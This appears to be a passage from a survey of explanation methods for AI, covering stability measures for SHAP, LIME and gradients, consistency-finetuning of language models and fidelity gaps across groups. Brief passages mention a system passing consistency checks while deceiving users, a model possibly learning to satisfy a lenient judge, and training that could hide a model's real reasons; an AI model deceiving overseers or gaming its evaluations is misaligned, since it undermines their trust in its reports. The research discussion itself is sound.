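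Sarpong and Commey list a finite limit on this ratio among the axioms proposed for explanation methods, and say that plain gradients violate it in practice. But the gradient in this example is exactly right. The first applicant gains 0.01 by raising the income rating by 0.01 and nothing by raising the other rating, and the reverse is true for the second applicant. A perfectly stable explanation, such as (0.5, 0.5) for both, would lead each of them to work on a rating that makes no difference.

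Neural networks are full of corners like this one. Their most common building block, the ReLU, returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns zero otherwise, so min(a, b) can be written as a − ReLU(a − b). Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the local Lipschitz estimate can be infinite for gradient explanations of ReLU networks.

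SHAP's explanations for the same two applicants differ much less. Compared with an applicant who has perfect ratings, the first applicant has SHAP values of −0.255 for income and −0.245 for repayment history, and the second has the same values swapped, so the ratio is 1. SHAP's averaging blurs the switch from one limiting factor to the other. Its values fairly describe how each applicant falls short of a perfect score, but someone who wants to know which rating to improve needs the gradient.

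Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and thought the answer depended on the explanation's purpose. An engineer debugging a model needs to see everything that affects the output, including erratic influences. Someone who wants to learn about the subject the model was trained on needs the features it uses consistently across similar inputs. For that purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted explanations to be even more stable than the model. The distinction seems right, but it means that a stability score cannot be judged without knowing what the explanation is for.

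### How much of the change comes from the model

Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, connect the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the model. They define explainer astuteness as the probability that two inputs from the data, no more than r apart, have explanations whose distance is at most λ times the distance between the inputs. They describe the model in the same way, by the probability that its output changes by at most L times the distance between the inputs. If that probability is at least 1 − α, then SHAP has an astuteness of at least 1 − β for

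λ = 2 × √d × L

where d is the number of features and β is at least as large as α.

The proof uses the fact that SHAP averages the differences between the model's outputs with and without a feature. When the input moves, each output changes by at most L times the distance, so their difference changes by at most 2L times the distance. Combining d features multiplies this limit by √d. For the bank's score, L is √(2² + 3² + 4²), or about 5.4, and the guaranteed limit is 18.7. The true ratio is 4, so the guarantee holds but is loose.

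This helps to locate a fault. If a model is smooth and the SHAP software still returns ratios above the limit, the computation is probably the cause, perhaps because it used too few samples. A rough model allows unstable explanations but does not guarantee them. The gap between α and β also matters, because SHAP runs the model on inputs with features removed, and a model that behaves smoothly on real applicants may be erratic on these artificial ones.

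Khan and colleagues prove similar limits for other methods that remove features, but not for gradients. The output of min(a, b) never changes faster than its inputs, so the model is very smooth by their definition. Its gradient still jumps, because the slope of the output can change abruptly where the output does not. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) has the same difficulty. It limits the change in an explanation to the model's sensitivity to its input multiplied by the explanation's sensitivity to the model's output. The two applicants have equal outputs and different explanations, so no finite number can describe that second sensitivity, and the limit does not restrict how much the explanation can change.

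Some newer stability measures are designed to account for the model's behaviour. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output or internal representation, as well as with the change in the input. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which applies these measures to models that recognize human movements, compares only inputs with the same prediction. *There is More to Attention* (2025) objects that the Lipschitz estimate penalizes correct explanations of an unstable model, and describes an alternative that penalizes an explanation only when it changes and the model's behaviour does not. These corrections help when the output jumps, as the bank's yes-or-no decision does at 60 points, but they don't help with min(a, b) if "behaviour" means only the output, because the output is 0.50 both times.

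Whether the two explanations should differ depends on how the model responds to changes in each input. Swapping the explanations tests this. If the second applicant's explanation predicts the effects of small changes for the first applicant just as well as the first applicant's own explanation does, the difference between them was unnecessary and the method is at fault. If it predicts them worse, the explanation had to change, as with min(a, b), where the swapped explanation is wrong about both ratings.

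### What smoothing gains and costs

SmoothGrad makes the gradient more stable by averaging it over randomly altered copies of the input. If the random changes to each rating have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first applicant's explanation becomes (0.53, 0.47) and the second's (0.47, 0.53). The ratio falls from 100 to 5.6.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that this happens in general. They also studied C-LIME, a version of LIME that draws its copies from a normal distribution around the case, weights them equally and keeps every feature. With unlimited samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad give identical explanations, so the same limit applies to both. On bankruptcy and online-shopping data, the explanations of neighbouring cases became more similar as the number of samples rose, and SmoothGrad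 needed fewer samples than C-LIME.

The published limit, the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, is too small by a factor of two because a step in the proof omits that factor when measuring the difference between two probability distributions. For min(a, b) with σ = 0.1, the published limit is 5, but the actual ratio is 5.6. The corrected limit is the largest gradient divided by σ, which is 10 in this case. The correction does not change the main conclusion that wider averaging gives more stable explanations, however many features there are.

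How much faithfulness smoothing loses depends on the size of the changes that the explanation has to predict. For tiny changes, the plain gradient is exact, while the smoothed one understates income's effect by about half. The comparison is different for changes of 0.1 starting from ratings of 0.50 and 0.51.

| Change | Actual effect on the score | Gradient predicts | Smoothed gradient predicts |
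|---|---|---|---|
| income rating up 0.1 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| income rating down 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| history rating up 0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.05 |
| history rating down 0.1 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.05 |

The gradient is exact in two cases and far off in two, while the smoothed version is moderately wrong in all of them. The average squared error is about 0.004 for the gradient and 0.002 for the smoothed version, so smoothing made the explanation more stable and, by this measure, more faithful.

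Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern in image models. They define infidelity as this average squared error over whatever changes the researcher considers meaningful. On handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient cut its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84 and the largest change in the explanation between neighbouring inputs from 0.86 to 0.23. On the larger ImageNet photographs, smoothing cut that largest change by about half but reduced infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24.

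Better scores did not make the smoothed explanations much more useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained two models to classify captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one by the image and the other by the caption, and asked 16 people to tell from an explanation whether a model relied on the image or the caption. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with smoothed gradients, which is no better than guessing. An explanation designed to minimize infidelity raised this to 88%. It had an advantage, because the researchers defined infidelity in that test by removing either the image or the caption, which was the same distinction people had to make.

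*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) also shows that results depend on the metric. Its smoothing procedure slightly lowered the usual faithfulness scores of some methods but significantly raised scores designed to be robust to noise. As Yeh and colleagues note, the most stable explanation is a constant, so smoothing can always go too far. With enough noise, every applicant to the min(a, b) lender gets an explanation of roughly (0.5, 0.5), including one with ratings of 0.1 and 0.9 whose score depends entirely on income.

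### Adding features to the explanation

One can also keep the input fixed and alter the explanation. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, treat an explanation as a set of selected features. They show the model only those features, with the rest masked, and then reveal a few more. If the selected features account for the prediction, revealing a few others should rarely change it.

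Ana's refusal is an example, with every hidden feature set to the average applicant's value. If the explanation is "income", the formula uses only her income and gives 50, a refusal. She is still refused if her debt is revealed (44), her years in work are revealed (54), or both are (48). If the explanation is "debt", the formula gives 64, an approval. She is still approved if her years in work are revealed (68), but she is refused if her income is revealed, with or without her years in work.

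An explanation has hard stability with radius r if adding up to r features never changes the prediction. Soft stability instead measures the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged, called the stability rate. With a radius of 2, and counting the case where nothing is added, the explanation "income" has a stability rate of 4/4 and "debt" has a rate of 2/4, so only "income" is hard stable.

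With real images, there are too many additions to check them all. Jin and colleagues divided each image into 196 patches and selected 49 for the explanation. The other 147 can supply up to three additions in 529,544 ways. They therefore draw additions at random, run the model on each, and use the observed share as an estimate of the stability rate. By a standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples N satisfies

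N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 samples are enough. The number of features and the complexity of the model don't affect this number, because the samples are used to estimate a single proportion.

The paper offers a similar guarantee for hard stability, but it is weaker than the name suggests. True hard stability means that no addition changes the prediction. Under the paper's guarantee, if 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it. That 5% could still be more than 26,000 of the 529,544 additions.

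An earlier method, MuS, gives guarantees that cover every addition, but they apply to a modified classifier that averages the original's predictions over many randomly masked copies of the input. MuS keeps each feature with probability λ, and its guarantees cover at most 1/(2λ) added features. Keeping a quarter of the features gives a maximum radius of 2 and lowers accuracy considerably. The sampling guarantee applies to the original classifier and works at any radius. Jin and colleagues found that milder averaging, which keeps at least half of the features, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

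Among the methods they tested on image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, above gradient-based methods, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had found gradient methods more stable. The findings are compatible because the two papers measure different things. A set of patches can be sufficient for a prediction even if the method would choose another set for a slightly different photograph. Soft stability also does not measure whether the selected features lead to the right prediction. It compares the prediction from each enlarged set with the prediction from the selected features alone, so an explanation that leads the model to predict a reef instead of a turtle could still have a high rate.

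### Different outputs and shared labels

The bank's standard refusal sentence would pass any comparison of similar inputs, so some researchers also require that non-identical objects not have identical explanations, which *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) calls separability. For example, if a model values one house at 500,000 and another at 450,000, the explanations for the two prices must differ.

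This is true of some explanation methods but not others. SHAP values add up to the difference between the output and the average output, so two houses with different prices cannot have the same values. But the bank's LIME weights are correctly the same for applicants with different scores. The requirement is also too strict about differences the model ignores. Two applicants who differ only in their telephone numbers should get the same explanation from any method. Explanations made of random numbers would pass, since no two sets would match. Separability is useful for catching explanations like the refusal sentence, but only alongside a test that catches noise.

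The Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is based on the assumption that inputs with the same label should have similar explanations, even if the inputs differ in other ways. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated SHAP values for film reviews that language models had classified as positive or negative, then averaged the cosine similarity of the values over pairs of reviews with the same label. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The scores ranged from about 0.005 to 0.22, depending on the model and the dataset, and Sakib and colleagues interpret low scores as a sign of unstable reasoning.

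A correct explanation of a perfectly consistent model can score just as badly. Suppose the bank also refuses Ben, who has an income of 50, a debt of 25 and 4 years in work. He scores 41, and his SHAP values are +20 for income, −45 for debt and −4 for years employed. Ana's are −20, −6 and +4. The cosine similarity between the two explanations is −0.14, although both are exact and the bank applied the same formula to both applicants. They differ because the bank refused Ana mainly for her low income and Ben mainly for his high debt. Film reviews can also be positive for different reasons, such as the acting or the plot.

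The comparison is even less meaningful for text, because SHAP gives a value to each word and two reviews contain different words. Sakib and colleagues don't explain how they matched the values between reviews. If they matched them by position, the score compares the value of the third word in one review with the value of the third word in another.

They also replaced some words with synonyms, which lowered the score of one model, BERT, from 0.110 to 0.095. The procedure compares the reworded reviews with one another, not with their originals. Comparing each review with its own reworded version would better test whether explanations stay stable under rewording, provided the model's prediction stayed the same.

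A shared label is therefore not enough reason to expect a shared explanation. A high score could even be a warning, because a model that used only a rating such as "10/10" in each review might produce more similar explanations than one that used the whole text. ESS could help find groups of cases that a model decides on different grounds, but someone would then have to check whether those grounds were legitimate.

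### How the choice of distance decides the score

All these measures depend on what counts as a small change. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's estimate is in points per thousand in Ana's case, although they describe it as having no units. If the bank recorded income in single units instead of thousands, raising it from 30,000 to 31,000 would still change the SHAP value by 2, but the ratio would fall from 2 to 0.002. Researchers usually rescale features to avoid this, and the choice of scale then determines how large a change in debt counts as equal to one more year in work.

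Percentages create a different problem, because the same change is a larger percentage of a value closer to zero. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* uses the percentage change in the explanation so that methods with different scales are comparable. Ana's SHAP value for income goes from −20 to −18, a change of 10%. For an applicant with the average income of 40, the same rise in income takes the value from 0 to 2, an infinite percentage change, although the formula treats the two applicants identically.

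Measures also differ in whether they report the worst case or the typical one. The table below shows four measures applied to the gradient of min(a, b), assuming that ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that neighbours are up to 0.02 apart.

| Measure | What it reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input | no upper limit near equal ratings |
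| Yeh and colleagues' sensitivity | largest change in explanation | 1.41 near equal ratings |
| Astuteness, with λ = 10 | share of neighbouring pairs with a ratio of at most 10 | about 0.99 |
| Relative output stability | largest change in explanation relative to change in output | no upper limit near equal ratings |

The explanation is the same in every row. It scores very badly on the first measure and very well on astuteness, because only about one pair in a hundred has its two inputs on opposite sides of the line where the ratings are equal. An applicant close to that line would care about the worst case, while a bank choosing software for all its customers might reasonably care more about the share of pairs affected.

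The choice of neighbours matters as much as the formula. Adding random noise to an application can produce a person who has worked for more years than they have lived, and the model's behaviour there may be irrelevant. When features are categories, there may be no small change to make, so for the COMPAS data Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared real defendants with one another instead of inventing new ones. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) generate artificial neighbours that resemble the observed data and average the results into a score between 0 and 1. However, they require such a score to be higher for realistic neighbours than for unrealistic ones. This will often be true, but a model's behaviour can also change sharply between two ordinary applicants, and a good measure should reveal that.

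Even the ranking of methods can depend on the measure. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) compares SmoothGrad with a variant that averages gradients slightly differently. The variant was more stable by some measures of similarity, but neither method was best overall. A stability score is therefore hard to use unless it is reported with the distance measure, the feature scaling and the method of choosing neighbours.

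## Whether an explanation given for one case holds for the next

Suppose the bank tells Ana that it refused her because her debt is 12. Then a different Ben, not the one with a debt of 25, applies with an income of 45, a debt of 12 and 2 years in work. He scores 90 − 36 + 8 = 62 and gets the loan. A financial adviser working for both could reasonably suspect that the bank made up its reason for refusing Ana.

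The contradiction is only apparent. A debt of 12 costs each of them 36 points. Ben gets 30 points more than Ana for his income and 16 fewer for his time in work, and the difference of 14 takes him past 60. The formula contains no fixed limit on debt. It approves anyone for whom

debt ≤ (2 × income + 4 × years employed − 60) / 3

and this limit is 8 for Ana and about 12.7 for Ben. The bank's explanation left out the income and the years in work that set Ana's limit. If the bank had told her that a debt of 12 was too high for someone with an income of 30 and 6 years in work, that would have been true and would have implied nothing about Ben.

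### What an explanation commits the speaker to

In *Interactive explainability* (2024), Simon Myers and the behavioural scientist Nick Chater argue that a system that explains itself should be able to answer the adviser's challenge. They note that the human brain is also a black box, since nobody can read a person's reasons from its about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. People still explain themselves, by justifying and defending what they say to a questioner who shares much of their background knowledge. Myers and Chater think AI need only be as explainable as people are, and propose the ability to justify and defend answers in this way as a key criterion for regulators.

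A questioner can challenge a statement only if it has consequences. Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, illustrate this with a man who explains his choice of food by saying that he prefers sausages to poultry. His explanation commits him beyond that meal, because his listeners will expect him to choose sausages the next time he has the option.

In an article for Warwick Business School, Chater and Myers write that people often invent plausible reasons for their choices afterwards, because they have no access to the processes behind those choices. People cope by cross-examining one another and checking for consistency over time, and Chater and Myers recommend treating AI systems the same way. They also warn that a system could pass all these checks while trying to deceive its users.

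An obvious objection to expecting an explanation to hold for the next case is that many explanation methods were never designed for that. LIME's weights, for example, are meant to hold only near one input. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) objects more fundamentally that black-box models and the methods that explain them do not give reasons at all. It argues that anyone who gives reasons for a decision must have recognizable concerns and beliefs and be able to say why the decision was right. Because these models and methods do not meet those conditions, the paper recommends treating their output as causal explanations. Readers who mistake it for reasons may form false expectations and rely on it too much.

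This narrows the commitment but doesn't remove it, because causal explanations also have implications. If Ana's debt caused her refusal, a smaller debt should have prevented it. How much an explanation implies about other people depends on its form.

| Explanation of Ana's refusal | What it implies about other cases |
|---|---|
| "Debt of 12: refuse" | The bank refuses everyone with a debt of 12, which is false of Ben |
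| "Owing 4 less would have been enough" | An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and 6 years in work gets the loan, which is true |
| LIME weight of −3 for debt | For applicants close to Ana, each extra thousand of debt costs 3 points, which is true |
| SHAP value of −6 for debt | Giving Ana the average debt adds 6 points, which is true here; in a more complicated model, −6 would be an average over many altered cases and imply nothing definite about any one of them |

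A provider who calls an explanation local should say which other cases it covers. Otherwise, the provider can dismiss any counterexample as too far from the original case, and readers cannot tell when the explanation is safe to use.

### Rules with exceptions

Human explanations allow for exceptions. In *Cheat Mastermind and Explainable AI*, Dix (2024) points out that a man who prefers sausages can eat turkey at Christmas without contradicting himself, if he can say that it is traditional. *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2022) formalizes this using non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel a conclusion that was justified before. The paper treats an explanation as a commitment that holds until a more specific explanation overrides it.

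Suppose the bank explains Ben's loan with the rule "accept anyone with a debt of 12, an income of at least 45 and at least 2 years in work". If this rule and Ana's, "refuse anyone with a debt of 12", have equal standing, the bank has contradicted itself about Ben. But Ana's rule covers everyone Ben's does and more, so Ben's is more specific. If the more specific rule takes precedence, the contradiction disappears.

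Under this solution, a bank that adds an exception after every surprising decision will never contradict itself, but its customers will never be able to predict its decisions. Cautious monotonicity, one of the properties that Paulino-Passos and Toni consider, would limit this. It requires that the explanation of an expected decision not cancel other expectations. Suppose a lender says it approves anyone earning over 40. It approves an applicant who earns 50 and has no debt, as everyone expected, but explains that it approves people earning over 45 only if they have no debt. Its customers must now revise what they believed about high earners with debts, although no decision had surprised them. Paulino-Passos and Toni suspect that this would bother users more than an explanation that adds new expectations. They leave open which explanation methods have the property and how much users care.

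### Dix and colleagues' types of inconsistency

Many explanations can work as small decision rules, so software can apply Ana's explanation to Ben's application and compare the result with the bank's decision. It can also apply Ben's explanation to Ana's application. If the bank told Ben it accepted him because he owed only 12, that would imply that Ana should have got a loan too.

Dix and colleagues classify the conflicts that can turn up in such comparisons by whether the decisions conflict or only the reasoning does, and by whether the model has changed in the meantime. The examples below apply their classification to the bank. Cara has the same income and years in work as Ana, but a debt of 20.

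| | The decision conflicts with the earlier one or its explanation | The decision fits, but the reasoning differs |
|---|---|---|
| Different applicant, same model | The bank refuses Ana for a debt of 12, then accepts Ben with the same debt | The bank refuses Ana for her low income, then refuses Cara for her high debt |
| Same applicant, retrained model | The weight on years employed rises from 4 to 6, and Ana now gets the loan with a score of 60 | The new model still refuses Ana, but mainly for her debt |

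Any of these conflicts can be legitimate. Dix and colleagues compare the retrained model to a doctor who changes a treatment after reading a new study, and to a nutritionist who still recommends a varied diet but now cites gut bacteria instead of vitamins. The same conflicts can also come from a model that generalizes badly, a wrong explanation or a random step in the explanation software. The classification identifies where a conflict occurs, but finding its cause requires testing the model. If the bank replaces Ana's income with Ben's and changes nothing else, her score rises to 78, which confirms that income was the condition missing from her explanation.

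Dix and colleagues think that a changed model generally needs less justification, because new data can reasonably change a decision. That seems too lenient when people act on the explanations they were given. Suppose Ana spends a year paying off 4 thousand of debt, as her counterfactual suggested, and meanwhile the bank raises the weight on debt from 3 to 4. She now has 7 years in work and scores 60 − 32 + 28 = 56, so the bank refuses her again. The first explanation was true when the bank gave it, but it was useful to her only if the bank kept to it or told her how long it would hold.

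### Four ways to deal with a conflict

Dix and colleagues propose four strategies. The least demanding is to highlight the conflict. The system keeps its past explanations, checks new decisions against them and flags any that differ. FRANK, a system that learns from human decisions, already runs a similar check on people, comparing their new decisions with rules given earlier. With highlighting, the adviser would learn that the bank knows about the mismatch between Ana and Ben, but not why it exists.

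The second strategy is to explain the conflict. Dix and colleagues suggest searching the training data for a case that lies between the two and shows where the earlier explanation stops working. One such case would be an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and 4 years in work, whom the bank accepts with exactly 60 points. This shows that a debt of 12 is not disqualifying in itself, but the adviser still has to work out what made the difference. The bank could state directly that Ben's higher income outweighed his shorter time in work.

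The third is to constrain the model so that later decisions agree with earlier explanations. One way is to invent training examples close to an old case but far from the existing data, label them as the old explanation implies, and retrain. Dix compares this to "Cheat Mastermind", a variant he imagined of the board game Mastermind. In the ordinary game, one player hides a row of coloured pegs and scores the other player's guesses. In Dix's variant, the hider may change the pegs during the game as long as the new row fits every score given so far. The scores never contradict each other, even though the row may have changed since the early ones were given.

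The last strategy is to ensure consistency by letting old explanations make new decisions. The algorithm builds up a collection of "patches", each consisting of a rule and the region in which it applies:

1. Start with the original model and no patches.
2. When a new case arrives, check whether it falls inside an existing patch.
3. If it does, use that patch's rule for both the decision and the explanation.
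4. If it doesn't, let the model decide, explain the decision, and store the explanation as a rule for the region around the case.

Ana arrives first, so the model refuses her and the bank stores the rule "debt of 12: refuse". Whether the rule then catches Ben depends on how the bank measures distance between applicants. Dix and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the features that matter in the explanation:

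distance(X, Y) = Σ w × (difference between X and Y on that feature)²

where w is the weight of each feature. If only the features mentioned in Ana's explanation have any weight, then only debt counts, and the distance between her and Ben is zero. He falls inside her patch however small it is, and the bank now refuses an applicant whom its own model would have accepted with 62 points. Using the sizes of Ana's SHAP values as weights gives a distance of 20 × 15² + 6 × 0² + 4 × 4² = 4,564, compared with 20 for the applicant who earns 31. With a sensible boundary, Ben would then be outside. An incomplete explanation thus does damage twice, once as a bad rule and once as a bad guide to where the rule applies.

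Decisions also depend on the order in which applicants arrive. If Ben had applied first and the bank had stored "debt of 12: accept", Ana would have got the loan. Patches can also overlap and lead to opposite decisions. Dix and colleagues say the system then needs a further rule or smaller patches.

The bank accepts these errors because they make its explanations completely faithful inside each patch, where the stated rule makes the decision. If it stored the full formula as its rule, it would make no errors but would not need patches. The method is therefore most attractive where a short rule is nearly as good as the model, or where applicants would rather have a predictable lender than a slightly more accurate one, though whether they would is unknown. Dix and colleagues call their strategies a partial roadmap and do not test them on people, so their suggestion that even highlighting a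 conflict may help keep users' confidence is a hypothesis.

### Training a language model to stick to its explanations

A language model answers each question separately, so nothing ensures that its answers are consistent with its earlier explanations. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives "all birds can fly" as the reason sparrows can fly, then answers "no" when asked whether penguins can. The second answer is correct, but anyone relying on the first explanation would have predicted "yes".

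Finetuning means training an existing model further on selected examples. Chen and colleagues constructed examples in which the answers to related questions agree:

1. They took a question with an explained answer, such as the one about sparrows.
2. GPT-4 wrote further yes-or-no questions that someone could answer from that explanation, such as the one about penguins.
3. Claude 2 answered the new questions with the first explanation in view.
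4. They finetuned Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, on the resulting questions, answers and explanations.

In the third step, the prompt told Claude to stick to the first answer even if its claims were wrong. The training answer about penguins is therefore that they can fly because all birds can. One of the worked examples in the prompt concludes that pigs can use chopsticks, because the first answer claimed that omnivores can.

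In the evaluation, the finetuned model answered a question and explained its answer, and GPT-4 wrote related questions. Another language model, standing in for a human reader, used the explanation to predict the finetuned model's answers to the related questions. Consistency is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers. If eight of ten predictions match, the score is 80%.

| | Consistency before | Consistency after | Relative gain reported |
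|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets used in training | 66.7% | 73.3% | 10.0% |
| Seven other datasets | 76.1% | 79.4% | 4.5% |

The gains are 6.6 and 3.3 percentage points. After training, the model still contradicted the simulated reader's expectation about a quarter of the time on the first group and a fifth on the second. The first average also depends heavily on one set of medical questions, where consistency rose by 12 points, compared with about 3 on the other two medical sets.

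Accuracy rose by two to three points on average in both groups, which is surprising for a method that deliberately preserves mistakes. The training data may have transferred some knowledge from the stronger models that generated it. When Llama 2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency improved by 4.4% but accuracy fell by 5.4%. Even with training data from the stronger models, accuracy fell on three of the seven new datasets, the three on which Llama 2 had initially been most accurate.

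Two of Chen and colleagues' examples show that finetuning can raise consistency by changing either the explanation or the model's answers to related questions. Asked whether a fourth season of the television series *The Flash* was coming, the original model explained that shows are typically cancelled after three seasons. That broad claim failed on every related question, and the finetuned model gave a more precise explanation. Asked which of two superhero films came out first, the model cited the release dates both before and after finetuning, but the explanation's consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model changed its answers to the related questions.

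### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, turn this difference into a choice. They ask a model how it handles a kind of request, separately give it a concrete request of that kind, and score how well the stated rule fits the response. Training then raises the expected score. The two parts of the training objective can be mixed in any proportion:

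total loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Training changes the model's explanations to match its behaviour when λ is 0, and its behaviour to match its explanations when λ is 1. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's stated rule was not to respond to requests that invoke stereotypes or discrimination, but it then wrote an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers when asked. Training the explanation removes this contradiction by making the stated rule more permissive, which doesn't make the model safer. Training the behaviour makes the model safer because it learns to refuse such requests.

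Pres and colleagues first tested explanation training on a task where the right explanation was a number. They taught a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. The model saw both flips and probabilities for half the coins, and only flips for the other half. It could imitate the coins in the second half but could not say how biased they were. The researchers then rewarded it on 40 of these coins for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips, and tested it on the remaining 10. The match between stated and actual bias, measured by R² (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true probabilities of all the other coins reached 0.62.

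The next experiment used rules about refusing requests. Explanation training raised a separate auditor model's score at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Behaviour training cut the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without making it refuse many more harmless requests. During training, the model itself judged whether a response fitted a rule, so it might have learned to satisfy a lenient judge. That is a less likely explanation for the improved predictions, because a separate model made them.

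Doi and colleagues also started from the behaviour, but they built the explanations themselves, using the influence of individual words on a prediction, and then trained models on them. For example, to make a counterfactual, they replaced a word with one associated with the model's second most probable answer. If Chen and colleagues had started from the behaviour, they would have kept the correct answer about penguins and rewritten the claim about all birds.

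### Whether consistent explanations are faithful

Chen and colleagues treat consistency and faithfulness as separate properties, but the two overlap if a faithful explanation is one that helps an observer predict related cases, as Mayne and colleagues propose. By that definition, the stated biases of the held-out coins did become more faithful, because they matched flips that training had not changed to fit them. Behaviour training can also produce a faithful explanation, as a patch does, by making the model follow the stated rule, but the explanation is then true only of the new model.

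A third possibility is that the explanation and the answers match only on the kinds of question used for training and testing. Suppose a lender rejects everyone from one district but says that it rejects people who earn under 35. If most people in the district earn less than that, questions about income will rarely expose the lie. Exposing it requires comparing two applicants with the same income from different districts. Chen and colleagues' method is unlikely to generate that pair, because GPT-4 writes questions that can be answered from the explanation, and the explanation does not mention districts. Their measure can therefore detect when a model contradicts its stated reason, but it is poorly suited to detecting when the real reason has been left out. Training a model to score well on such a measure could easily make omissions harder to notice.

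*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) measures whether the reasoning written by one model carries over to the behaviour of others. If it does, the reasoning is probably informative about the problem, but the model that wrote it could still have reached its answer some other way.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use experiments to look for the real reason for a model's behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompt to test what makes the behaviour disappear. Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had evidently relied on the parameter names instead of working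 through the arithmetic, a cause few people would have thought to ask about.

Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source, and on a separate task of predicting whether removing a hint that researchers had planted in a question would change the answer. This is good evidence that the models learned something broader than a memorized way of sounding consistent. But they only had to answer yes or no about an edit someone else had proposed. Training them to write open explanations, where they would have to name the cause unprompted, gave weaker and mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more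 general questions.

Reading the model's internal activity did not solve these problems in a test by Karvonen and colleagues, who gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for doing so and asked it to predict the effects of edits on two other models. None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with them. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the output of one tool, which describes internal activity in ordinary language, identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Making the edit and running the model again is still more reliable.

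## Explanation quality for different groups of people

A bank can explain every decision in the same way and still give some groups much better explanations than others. Suppose it summarizes its formula for the public as "we lend to anyone who earns at least 35". This is exactly right for people with the average applicant's debt of 10 and 5 years in work, but someone with the same debt and 1 year in work needs an income of 43. If recent immigrants typically have 1 year in work, those who earn between 35 and 43 would wrongly expect a loan, even though the rule doesn't mention immigration and nobody meant to treat them differently.

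### Two fidelity gaps

An explanation such as this rule, or LIME's weighted sum, is itself a small model, so one can count how often its output matches the decision it is supposed to explain. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, call the result fidelity and define two gaps. If F is the fidelity for everyone and F₁, F₂ and so on are the fidelities for each group, then

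largest shortfall from the average = the largest value of F − Fⱼ over all groups j

mean difference between groups = the average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups

Suppose the bank checks its rule on 1,000 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Rule matches the decision | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established workers | 800 | 776 | 97% |
| Recent graduates | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Recent immigrants | 50 | 30 | 60% |
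| Everyone | 1,000 | 941 | 94.1% |

The largest shortfall is 34.1 percentage points, and the mean difference is (7 + 37 + 30) / 3, or 24.7 points. A buyer who knew only the average would think the rule was very good, but it is wrong for two in five immigrants.

### The first audits

Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in four datasets, which covered incomes, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. On each dataset, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They then explained these models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of simple model that approximate the original across all cases.

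The paper's summary reports gaps of up to 7% between groups and up to 21% below the average, but some of the detailed results are worse. When LIME explained the neural network trained on incomes, its fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women. Most of the other differences between groups were below 5 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because SHAP values always add up to the model's output. For the same reason, this measure cannot detect an error in how SHAP divides the output among the features. When the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features, as designers often do to make them readable, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

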